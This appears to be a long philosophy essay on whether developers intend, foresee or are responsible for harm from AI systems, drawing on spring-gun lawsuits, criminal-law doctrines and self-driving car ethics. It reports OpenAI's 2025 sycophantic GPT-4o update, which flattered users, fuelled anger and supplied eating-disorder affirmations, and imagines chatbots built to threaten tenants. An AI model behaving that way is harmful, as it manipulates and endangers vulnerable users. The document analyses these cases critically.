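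Whether a harm counts as intended can depend on how the intended harm is described. Suppose the companion company intends to keep users online for longer than they would like, and one of them loses her job after staying up every night. Her dismissal seems to be a further consequence if the company intended her to lose time, but looks more like an instance of the intended harm if it intended her to lose control over her life. The description has to come from the company's actual plan, which may not be precise enough to distinguish the two.

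The crisis chatbot company does not intend for anyone to die, not even some unspecified person, and knowing the victims' names would not change that.

### Intentions that depend on a condition

Many of a developer's decisions have the form "if this arises, do that". Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, shows that such sentences are ambiguous, using an example from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*. "If Don Giovanni invites the statue, the statue will dine with him" could be a prediction that the statue will form an intention once invited, or it could mean that the statue already intends to dine with him if invited. Only the second is a conditional intention. Ferrero argues that such an intention is in force from the start, so anyone who has it should already be preparing for the occasion and avoiding conflicting plans.

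Suppose a letting agency trains a chatbot to threaten tenants with eviction if they report mould. Before anyone has reported any, the agency already intends to frighten whoever does, and it will not need to make a new decision when a complaint arrives.

The agency may sincerely hope that nobody complains. Ferrero describes a similar attitude in Masetto, another character in the opera, who intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto would much rather that Don Giovanni never tried. If he never does, Masetto's intention will lapse without being carried out, but he still intends the beating while the danger lasts. Likewise, the agency's hope that it will never need to threaten anyone does not make the threats side effects.

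For a conditional plan, the counterfactual test should therefore start by assuming that the condition has been met. If a tenant has complained and the chatbot's threats frightened nobody, the agency would have a reason to change the chatbot, because the threats are there to stop people complaining. The chatbot company would have no reason to change anything if someone in crisis received a bad reply that did no harm.

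Ferrero argues that a conditional intention is no weaker a commitment than an unconditional one, since it differs only in applying to fewer situations. He adds that we can learn something about a person's reasons from the conditions they choose. If a chatbot threatens only the tenants whose complaints would cost the agency money, that is some evidence of what the threats are for. It is weaker evidence if nobody chose the condition and the pattern emerged from training on a reward for reducing repair costs.

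### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a real case in which a developer's intentions are open to question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, more recent data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

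The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI website.

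OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of their pre-release tests specifically tracked it. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and even those who felt something was off did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable reactions of users who had tried the model, and later described its decision to release the update as "the wrong call".

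OpenAI's rules for releasing models made that choice easier. Owens points out that someone with a sensible policy of running every day will ignore rain, but not a threat to his health. OpenAI had likewise decided in advance which problems could stop a launch. The safety tests that could do so mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. A worrying change in personality was not formally a reason to stop a launch.

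After the episode, OpenAI committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up facts) as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user data look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some users volunteer to test models early. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

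Flattery probably earned the model more reward, but this does not show that OpenAI wanted it to flatter people. The counterfactual test applies to the developer's plan, and the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose the flattery disappeared and the model lost some thumbs-up ratings as a result. If OpenAI wanted useful answers and used ratings to measure them, it would have no reason to bring the flattery back. If it wanted approval for its own sake, or because approval keeps customers, it would, and the case would resemble the companion app.

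Some evidence supports the more charitable interpretation. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. But user complaints gave it a reason to do so regardless of what it had originally wanted.

It is harder to say how far OpenAI foresaw the harm. It knew about the general risk and had a vague warning about this model, but it does not seem to have expected what happened. The release therefore falls between causing unforeseen harm and knowingly accepting it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Keeping the update after that would have meant accepting a known by-product of its training.

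Outsiders know about the testers' doubts because OpenAI disclosed them in its second explanation, published three days after the first. The first did not mention the doubts, and the blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". Without the second explanation, the release would have looked much more like a pure surprise.

In 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, users found an instruction in its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were strictly relevant. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports OpenAI's explanation that a personality setting had set off the habit of mentioning them. The habit may have surprised the company at first, but whoever wrote the instruction clearly knew about it. If the habit had been dangerous, anyone who released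 the tool after that would have foreseen the danger, even if they hoped the instruction would prevent it.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour in its models. It also published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. If a later model behaves in one of the ways those reports describe, OpenAI will find it difficult to say that nobody could have expected it.

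## Does it matter that the decision comes before any victim exists?

The crisis chatbot company releases its system before some of the people it will harm are in crisis. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced an example with a much longer gap between the decision and its victims in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*. Someone hides a bomb in a closet at a new elementary school and sets it to go off in thirty years. The children it will kill have not yet been conceived.

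If a bomber sets a thirty-year timer to kill children who are not yet born, the delay does not excuse him. He intends their deaths as fully as if he had set the timer the night before, and the children have the same complaint against him. He cannot have any particular child in mind, but an extortionist who poisons a jar of jam also intends to harm whoever buys it without knowing who that will be.

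In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone who carelessly leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the child would have walked through unhurt, so he has harmed someone who did not exist when he acted. Parfit compares this distance in time with distance in space. A person who shoots an arrow into a distant wood, and should have known that somebody might be there, is grossly negligent. It is no excuse that the victim was far away or that the archer could not identify them.

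Parfit was arguing against economists who give later effects less weight simply because they are later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He accepts that distant effects tend to be harder to predict, but this is a reason to give less weight to less likely harms, whenever they occur. The crisis chatbot company knows its failure rate, so it cannot discount the harm as uncertain either. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that time alone should not reduce the weight of someone's welfare. He suspects they have overlooked reasons that depend on who is acting and for whom, but he has to answer Parfit's objection that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms.

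Parfit's glass wounds a child who would have existed anyway. But some choices affect who is born. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby now, she gives it a bad start in life, but if she waited several years, she would have a different child, so it is hard to say that she has made this one worse off. A chatbot's bad reply doesn't usually raise this puzzle, because the person who receives it would have existed anyway and would have been safer with a good reply.

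### Devices that act without their maker

In the early nineteenth century, some English landowners protected their woods and gardens with spring guns, which were loaded shotguns that fired when someone touched a hidden wire. Lyons discusses two of the resulting lawsuits in *Of Peacocks, Tulips, And Shotguns*. In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a spring gun injured a man who had gone into a private wood to gather nuts, despite noticeboards about the guns and a warning from his companion. The judges unanimously rejected his claim. Chief Justice Abbott believed that many landowners who set such guns did not intend to injure anyone, because they expected the notices to keep people out.

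Bird v Holbrook (1828) had the opposite outcome. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden, and after a theft he set a spring gun there. He put up no notice, because he wanted to catch the thief. Bird climbed over the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's peahen, and the gun badly wounded his leg. The Court of Common Pleas held Holbrook liable. One of the judges remarked that Holbrook could not lawfully have shot Bird in person, and that nobody may do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly.

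The Iowa Supreme Court applied the same principle in Katko v Briney (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into repeatedly. They tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door and was shot, losing much of one lower leg. The court upheld a jury's award of $30,000, a third of it in punitive damages. It held that a person may not use deadly force merely to protect property, whether directly or through a device.

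Holbrook and the Brineys were elsewhere when their guns went off, and they could not have known who would touch the wire. The courts judged them by what they had decided when they set the guns. In a 1922 case that Lyons quotes, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that an injury from such a gun is no more justified than if the person who set it "had held the gun and fired it".

It is less clear that everyone who sets a spring gun intends to injure people. The natural law theorist John Finnis thinks that a landowner who sets one has a real, though conditional, intention to shoot trespassers, even if he hopes that none will come. The essayist Sydney Smith made a similar point at the time of Ilott, writing that a landowner who trusted the notice to keep everyone out would not need a gun. Lyons answers that loaded guns make the notice believable, so the landowner may want only the fear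 they cause and may regret any injury.

Lyons has a reasonable case about Ilott, but his answer would not help Holbrook or the Brineys. A gun cannot frighten off an intruder who doesn't know it is there, so it could protect the tulips or the farmhouse only by hurting him. Edward Briney testified that he did not intend to injure anyone, but he had first aimed the gun to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered it towards the legs at his wife's suggestion.

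Someone who sets a spring gun can intend the harm it does later, in his absence, but that doesn't mean that whoever sets up an automatic system intends all the harm it does. The crisis chatbot's bad replies, for example, are not meant to harm anyone.

Warren Quinn defended punishment by imagining devices that identify people who commit crimes and automatically harm them afterwards. He argued that people could have a right to set up such devices, because the threat would protect them from attack, and that setting up a system of punishment is morally equivalent. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, objects that the two are not alike, because once someone has programmed the device and someone else has broken the law, nobody makes a further choice about whether to inflict harm. Cogley concludes, as Quinn admitted, that whoever deploys the device merely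 foresees the harm, whereas people who punish an offender intend it.

The lack of a further choice cannot make the harm merely foreseen. Suppose Feinberg's bomber loses access to the school once he has set the timer. He too has no further choice, but he still intends the deaths. If the owner of Quinn's device intends no harm, that must be because he wants only the threat and gains nothing when the device carries it out.

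A developer might also say that it warned people. Larry Alexander, in *The Doomsday Machine*, imagines a satellite that detects every crime, checks that the offender has no excuse, and instantly disintegrates him, even for deliberate overparking. Everyone knows about the satellite and nobody can stop it. Alexander argues that this is a precaution, like a moat, rather than excessive punishment, and that it is permissible so long as its victims have fair notice and no right to do what triggers it. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, finds it far from obvious how warning someone that we will harm her helps to justify doing it. Even if Alexander is right, his argument does not extend to a chatbot's users. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may give them some warning, but someone who asks it for help in a crisis is doing nothing wrong.

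### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Criminal law generally requires a guilty act and a guilty mind at the same time. If a man plans to shoot his uncle tomorrow but runs him over by accident today, he has not murdered him, because he was not trying to kill anyone when he drove. The result of the act can come later, however. Someone who posts a poisoned cake commits murder even if he is asleep when the recipient eats it and dies. A developer's state of mind on the day of release can therefore matter even if the first injury comes a year afterwards.

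When a defendant has no guilty mind at the moment of harm, or has an excuse, courts sometimes look at what he did earlier. Emil Decina lost control of his car during an epileptic seizure and killed four children. In 1956 New York's highest court held that the state could prosecute him because he had chosen to drive alone knowing that he was liable to seizures. Lawyers call this prior fault. Finkelstein and Katz, in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, discuss a more calculated version, in which someone deliberately arranges the conditions that would normally excuse him. German lawyers call this *actio libera in causa*. For example, a man might get very drunk so that he will attack an enemy and be able to blame the drink.

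A developer that says it had no control over a particular reply is in a position similar to Decina's. The statement may be true, but the complaint is about the decision to release the system. However, Decina's prior fault depends on what he knew when he got into the car, and a developer's depends on what it knew at release, not on what it discovered later.

Courts apply another doctrine, transferred intent, when the harm falls on someone other than the intended victim. In R v Latimer (1886), a man swung his belt at another man in a pub, and it glanced off and badly cut a woman standing nearby. The court upheld his conviction for maliciously wounding her, treating his intent towards the man as if it had been towards her. The harm must still be of the kind the defendant intended, as in the matching that Hurd and Moore describe. In R v Pembliton (1874), a man threw a stone at some people and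 broke a window instead, and the court quashed his conviction for malicious damage because he had not intended to damage anything.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited this doctrine in Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 1994). A man had stabbed his pregnant girlfriend. She recovered but gave birth prematurely, and the baby lived for only about four months. The prosecution argued that he had murdered the child, but he had intended to seriously injure only the mother, not the child she would later have. A murder conviction would have required the court to transfer his intent twice, from the mother to the foetus and then from the foetus to the child after birth, and the Lords refused to do this. They held that he could still be guilty of manslaughter, even though the child had not been born when he attacked, because manslaughter in these circumstances required only an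 unlawful and dangerous act that caused the death.

The manslaughter ruling fits the moral view in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* that a child injured in the womb and later born has been harmed, even if no being with interests existed at the time of the injury. The court's refusal to call it murder had more to do with the man's intent, which was directed at somebody else. The doctrine isn't needed in the case of Feinberg's bomber, because he wants to kill whichever children are in the school. Nor can it make the deaths in the crisis chatbot case intentional, because the company doesn't intend to harm anybody and so a court has no intent to transfer.

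### Victims whom nobody had in view

A developer could concede all this and still say that it never wronged the particular person who died, because it had never heard of them. Lewinsohn examines this kind of excuse in *‘I Didn’t Know It Was You’*. Suppose somebody does something today that creates an unreasonable risk for anyone who is in a certain building at noon tomorrow. He has excellent evidence that Hector will be there and that Bertha will be across town, but Hector stays away and Bertha is in the building. If Bertha is hurt, the person who created the risk cannot refuse to compensate her on the ground that he could not have known she would be there. Hector has no claim, even though he had seemed to be the one in danger.

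Lewinsohn explains these verdicts with what he calls a danger-making property. This is a feature, such as being in the building at noon, that exposes whoever has it to the risk that made the act unreasonable. He argues that in law, a careless person owes a duty to everyone who turns out to have the feature, including people they could not have predicted or even thought about.

Not knowing who the victim will be is also no excuse when the wrongdoer knows that he will cause harm. In another version, he knows that his act will severely burn everyone in the building, but he is devoted to Bertha and sincerely believes that she is elsewhere. If she is burned, he has plainly wronged her, although he showed no lack of concern for her in particular. Lewinsohn grants that saying "I didn't know it was you" might save the friendship, but it does not excuse the act.

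A small risk to each person does not remove the wrong either. Lewinsohn imagines a man hurrying for an early train at Grand Central Station who spills liquid on the stairs and leaves it there. Any one person is very unlikely to fall, but so many people pass through that the chance somebody will is high enough to make leaving the spill negligent. Whoever slips can resent him and expect an apology and compensation.

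In the crisis chatbot example, the danger-making property would be something like being in suicidal crisis and asking the chatbot for help. Two extra deaths in a million conversations is a risk of 1 in 500,000 per conversation. If the release was unreasonable, someone who died after a bad reply was wronged, even though that risk was tiny and even if she was happy and healthy on release day. Lewinsohn's argument does not show that the release was unreasonable.

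Hurd and Moore think negligence should not be defined relative to a class of endangered people, because this lets people avoid paying for harm they culpably cause to anyone outside that class. Lewinsohn doubts that people's interests or rights can explain where the boundary falls, and thinks it rests on social and institutional practices. On either view, a developer has no defence in not having known who the victim would be.

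### The choice to leave a system running

After a landowner sets a spring gun and goes home, the gun stays as he left it, and he may learn nothing more until it fires. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers, however, can monitor, correct or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update.

Two English cases suggest how the law might treat a danger that somebody notices only after creating it. In Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident. When the policeman told him to move, he switched off the engine and was slow to comply. He argued that he had no guilty mind when he drove onto the foot, and that leaving the car there was not an act. The court held that driving onto the foot and staying there were one continuing act, and that he had a guilty mind during that act once he decided to stay. In R v Miller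 (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room to go back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, having started the fire, he had to take reasonable steps to deal with it once he realised the danger.

Fagan seems the closer comparison for a chatbot that the developer hosts, because the developer's computers keep producing the replies. Miller fits a model that people have downloaded. The developer may no longer be doing anything, but it created the danger and may still be able to warn users or publish a safer version.

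Suppose, contrary to the original example, that the crisis chatbot company has tested its system carefully and releases it believing it is safe. After three months it discovers the true failure rate. By then there have been about 2,500 bad replies and an expected 0.5 extra deaths, harm the company did not foresee. If it changes nothing for the rest of the year, it should expect another 7,500 bad replies and 1.5 more deaths, and it now foresees that harm. It still doesn't intend any of the deaths, but it can no longer defend the later ones by citing what it knew at release.

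Knowing about the harm does not automatically oblige the company to switch the system off. In those nine months about 742,500 people in crisis would get a good reply, and some of them might otherwise have nobody to talk to. The company has to compare leaving the system alone with correcting it, restricting it or withdrawing it, and a correction may cause new problems.

If the company decides in November to leave the system alone, a bad reply in December partly reflects that decision. The claim that everything was fixed in advance is therefore true of a single reply but not of the whole period in which people use the system.

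The possibility of fixing a flawed system later counts in favour of releasing it only to the extent that the developer is actually watching for problems and prepared to act on them. An argument by Robert Nozick, which Katz quotes in *Preempting Oneself*, helps to show why. Nozick compares a country that is growing stronger and may attack its neighbour within ten years with a country that is about to use a new weapon. The weapon has the same probability of conquering the neighbour, and otherwise does nothing. He thinks the cases differ because the stronger country would still have to decide to attack, whereas nobody needs to make another wrong decision for the weapon to do its damage. Releasing a chatbot with a known failure rate is like using the weapon in this respect, since people will get bad replies unless someone steps in.

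Alexander raises the opposite possibility, that people might want to give up control. He imagines a castle owner who comes home to find a trespasser, who had fair warning, being attacked in the moat by crocodiles that the owner can call off with a whistle. Alexander asks whether the owner must whistle, and notes that if he must, people have "a great incentive" to build machines that nobody can stop. A developer could similarly publish a model for anyone to download so that it never has to decide whether to withdraw it. There can be good reasons to publish a model, such as letting outside researchers study it. But if the owner ought to call off the crocodiles, he can hardly escape that obligation by throwing away the whistle before he goes out. Likewise, a developer that publishes a model to avoid such decisions is responsible for having made the harm harder to stop.

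## What has the debate about self-driving cars shown?

Philosophers first argued at length about harm programmed in advance when companies began testing self-driving cars. Even a perfect car will sometimes crash, because it cannot stop instantly when someone steps out in front of it. A human driver can only react by reflex, but a developer can decide months or years earlier what its cars will do.

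Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argued that developers would have to choose what, and sometimes whom, their cars should hit. He wrote that programming a car to hit one kind of object rather than another "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". Suppose a car must swerve into one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit him. This rule penalises him for being careful, and other riders may stop wearing helmets because of it. A rule that favours hitting sturdy vehicles would likewise endanger people who bought a car for its safety.

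A developer can write a crash rule that picks people out by some feature, as a weapon does, without intending to hurt them. By the counterfactual test, the developer of the helmet rule does not intend the rider's injuries, because the rule selects him on the grounds that his helmet makes him more likely to survive. The better objection is that the rule is unfair to him. If a rule instead made a car with failed brakes steer into a smaller car in order to stop, its developer would be using the people in the smaller car, which is what Quinn objected to in the terror bomber.

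Lin also thinks that having time to plan makes a developer more responsible than a driver. He imagines a car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. The car detects a truck about to hit it from behind and turns out of the way, as programmed. Its passenger avoids a minor injury, but the truck hits the children. People might forgive a driver who did this in a panic. Lin thinks that a programmer who had deliberately planned this response a year earlier might face a charge of premeditated homicide, and that one who had never thought of such a case might face a charge of gross negligence.

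A programmer may also know that a rule for dodging trucks will occasionally endanger someone else, but reasonably expect it to prevent far more injuries than it causes. She foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. Whether she acts wrongly depends partly on whether she looked for a better rule, such as one that makes the car check the crossing first.

Lin compared these choices to trolley cases, which developed from Foot's runaway tram example. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, replied that programming a car differs from facing a trolley case in three ways. First, the person at the switch decides alone and immediately, knowing only a few facts, whereas many people plan a car's responses in advance and can consider anything relevant. Second, trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which the people who sell cars or allow them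 on the road cannot ignore. Third, the outcome of each choice is known in a trolley case but can only be estimated for a car.

Nyholm and Smids illustrate the last difference with a truck heading straight for a car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. But the truck driver may brake, and the man may jump aside. Many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill him might accept a 1% risk of killing him to save the five. Nyholm and Smids add that minimising expected deaths may be more suitable as an aim for people planning in advance than as a standard for judging a driver's split-second reaction.

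### When a machine is the immediate agent

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard also points out that in a trolley case a person either acts or holds back, whereas in a driverless car the machine does this and people only designed it. She asks what this means for the distinction between doing harm and merely allowing it. That distinction is separate from the one between intended and foreseen harm. The tactical bomber does harm that he only foresees, while someone who lets an enemy drown to be rid of him allows harm that he intends.

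She explains the distinction with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by parking his car in its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob may not push the boulder but may drive on past it, although in both cases he survives only if Victor dies.

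Woollard argues that people's bodies and possessions would not really belong to them without two kinds of protection. A laptop is hardly mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I must type up strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would harm me. Bob intrudes on what belongs to Victor when he pushes the boulder, and a duty to block it would intrude on what belongs to Bob. The distinction therefore protects victims from being harmed and gives agents some freedom not to help, though neither protection is absolute.

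The body of a driverless car's victim still belongs to her, but it is unclear whether the car is more like a driver, who can violate her rights, or like lightning, which cannot. Woollard describes two views. On one, such machines are closer to natural disasters because they have no beliefs or desires. On the other, they could in principle make moral judgements, much as a company can. She suspects that existing concepts may not settle the question, and that society may have to adopt a convention.

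We already have something like a convention for ordinary cars. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we say that she hit him, even though she did nothing. Quinn tried to explain how inaction can count as doing harm with the case of a man on a train, on his way to rescue five people. He sees a person on the track ahead and deliberately lets the train run on, because stopping would make him too late. Quinn thought the man does harm through the train because he controls it and intends it to continue. Woollard objects that someone who lets a rolling log hit his enemy when he could block it also has control and intention, but only allows the harm. The frightened driver does harm without intending the car to continue.

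Under Quinn's test, the crisis chatbot company would not count as doing harm through the chatbot's bad replies, because it controls the chatbot but does not intend those replies. The case of the frightened driver shows why this is too lenient. If people can do harm through a car without intending what the car does, a company might do harm through a chatbot in the same way.

Woollard's main case in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* is about a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is stuck. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it carries on, it will crush the pedestrian. She credits an earlier version to Frances Kamm, who imagined a preprogrammed ambulance in 1996. Woollard thinks the car must stop, just as a trolley driver would have to. One person dies either way, so counting deaths cannot explain why. She concludes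 that some constraint against doing harm must apply to driverless cars, even if its exact form is unsettled.

The freedom not to help is harder to transfer to a machine. Woollard discusses a case from Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), which defends the relevance of such examples. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene.

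Woollard asks who would bear this demand. She sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, and supposes that the car is empty. The car has no body of its own that needs protecting in the way a person's does. The programmers must give it some response anyway, and programming it to intervene need not take more work than programming it to hold back. If the law protected the programmers from liability, society could reasonably require cars to minimise deaths as a condition of using the road.

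If a self-driving car could prevent a crash only by putting itself in the way, any passengers would have a strong objection. Nobody would be asking them to do anything, so their objection would be that someone was endangering them by using the car they are sitting in. The distinction that gave a driver the freedom not to help now protects passengers from harm, and Woollard notes that in this form it resembles double effect.

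A similar point applies to chatbots. A person who gets a call from a distressed stranger at three in the morning may sometimes be excused for going back to bed, because her time and energy are her own. A company cannot claim this excuse for a chatbot that fails to mention a helpline, because the chatbot doesn't need sleep. The company can cite costs or the risk of false alarms, but those reasons concern its business and its other users.

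### Bystanders and people who create the danger

Woollard's hospital case could have another explanation. The passenger is using the car and benefiting from it, while the pedestrian is just in its way. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, make this kind of difference central. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had argued that self-interested people should want every car to minimise harm, since none of them knows what position they will be in during a future crash. Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would support John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save at least two patients. This would improve everyone's chance of survival, but most people find it unacceptable.

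Hübner and White would allow cars to minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but not to bring uninvolved people into it. They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved. The first is based on rights, and counts people as uninvolved if they would be safe as long as the car took no action. The second is based on claims, and depends on whether people chose to enter traffic, benefit from it and could expect to be safe where they were. Both protect a customer in a roadside café. The first also protects a driver in the next lane, who would be safe if the car did not swerve, but the second does not, because that driver chose to take part in traffic. Hübner and White do not say which version is better.

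The version based on rights is hard to apply to a moving car because it is unclear what counts as taking no action. A car that stops steering on a bend may go straight into the café. The version based on claims avoids this problem, but it treats everyone who chose to be on the road alike, including those who caused the emergency.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that it matters who created the danger. In one of his cases, three students race each other home from a party and leap over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering at a man on the pavement. Kauppinen says she must not, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on her. In a second case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign onto a road they reasonably believe is closed to traffic. They are no more responsible for the danger than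 the man on the pavement, so Kauppinen would let the driver steer towards him to save them. Hübner and White would presumably protect the man in both cases, since he has done nothing to become involved.

Kauppinen then applies the idea to the car's own user. Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with him inside. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to travel in a machine he knew could endanger people, and Janey made no such choice. A driver in his position might be allowed to put their own survival first, but the programmer is a third party, and Kauppinen thinks she should direct more of the risk towards Jerry. Because his responsibility is slight, the car might even choose at random, with a 4/5 chance of endangering him and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey.

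The programmer is a less neutral third party than this suggests, because her company also knew the risk and earned money by putting the car on the road. By Kauppinen's own reasoning, the company shares responsibility for the danger. Although it cannot take Jerry's place in the ravine, it can pay compensation and spend more on preventing such crashes.

Kauppinen doubted that cars could soon tell reckless people from unlucky ones. He took this as a reason to keep human drivers in some crowded places, even if that meant more accidents overall. Automation could save many lives, he wrote, but "it would not necessarily save the right lives". Software has improved a great deal since then, but a split-second guess about why someone is in the road still seems a poor basis for deciding whether to hit them.

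### How far to trust reactions to crash cases

All these arguments rely partly on how people react to invented emergencies. The largest collection of such reactions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed millions of people cartoon-like pictures of crashes and asked what the car should do. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that the answers varied between countries, for example on whether to spare the young before the old. Related surveys found that people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm but their own to protect whoever was inside. The philosopher John Harris objected that gut reactions to cartoons should not settle matters of life and death.

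A more general reason for doubt is that, after half a century, philosophers have not agreed on a principle that explains people's reactions to trolley cases. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but most accept dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a switch. It is hard to see how the trapdoor could make killing him any better. If reactions to trolley cases depend on details like this, reactions to car crashes probably do too.

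More general judgements seem safer to rely on, such as that people who choose to drive should not shift the danger onto pedestrians. These may also come from reactions to cases, but to a much wider range of cases. Woollard's argument holds up fairly well against this criticism, because she also explains why people need protection from being harmed. Kauppinen's idea that people should bear the consequences of their own risky choices is also general. His lottery has less support, because his argument doesn't show why the odds should be four to one.

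### Training a car to drive

Even a perfect answer to every crash case might not tell a developer what to do. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends (2020) are not persuaded by the differences Nyholm and Smids identify, because a thought experiment can easily include an 80% chance that the switch works or specify who would be legally liable. They think it matters more that these cars rely on machine learning, so developers choose training examples instead of writing out each response.

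Suppose one programmer wants to train a self-driving car only on examples of ordinary driving, and another wants half the examples to show unavoidable accidents, which are rare but serious. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and get it into more accidents. If she is right, and they both want to save as many lives as possible, they should leave the accidents out. The resulting car might hit five people instead of one in a rare kind of crash. Basl and Behrends argue that the programmers would still have followed their principle correctly, because they applied it to everything the car does.

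This weakens Lin's comparison with targeting. Nobody wrote a rule to hit the five, and nobody's plan depends on their deaths. If the programmers notice the pattern in tests and release the car anyway, they foresee the harm without intending it. But a developer could still train a car to target people, for example by labelling collisions with helmeted riders as the desired response and training the car on those examples.

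### Rolling stops and driverless taxis

Developers also make many less dramatic choices about how a car drives. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that attention to trolley cases has distracted people from design choices that matter far more. One such choice led to a recall in 2022. Tesla had programmed some of its cars to roll slowly through certain junctions where every driver must stop. According to its recall report to the US road safety regulator, a car running the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software could do this at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It could do so only if it detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

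Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020. After meeting the regulator in January 2022, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. A human driver still had to supervise the cars, but Tesla had decided in advance when they would break the law.

Tesla intended the cars to roll through stop signs, but nothing suggests that it intended anyone to get hurt, and the conditions it chose were meant to avoid that. The recall shows that a regulator can object to unlawful behaviour that a company has chosen, without waiting for a victim or proving that the company wanted one. Tesla's choice was also easy to see because the limits were specific numbers. A car that learned from recordings of human drivers might pick up the same habit without anyone choosing a speed. Its developer would have to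 discover the habit through testing and then decide whether to train it away.

Most of this debate took place while driverless cars were still experimental. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. By November 2026, Fortune reported, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, found 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to drive around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets. At the end of the month, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have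 a fix.

An 82% reduction means about 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100. That is a strong argument for the cars, and a developer who weighed only rare dilemmas would miss it. But some of the people hurt in those 18 crashes might have been safe among human drivers, so it may be wrong to say that the technology merely failed to save them. The total also does not show how the remaining risk is divided between passengers and pedestrians, which Hübner and White would want to know, as would Kauppinen.

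### Lessons for other trained systems

Nyholm and Smids's points about planning and uncertainty apply more strongly to chatbots, which are used in a far wider range of situations than cars are. Woollard's protection for victims also applies, because a person harmed by a chatbot's reply has as much claim to her own life as a pedestrian does. Kauppinen's default is harder to apply, because the person at risk from a bad reply is usually the user, and someone who asks for help in a suicidal crisis has hardly chosen that risk freely.

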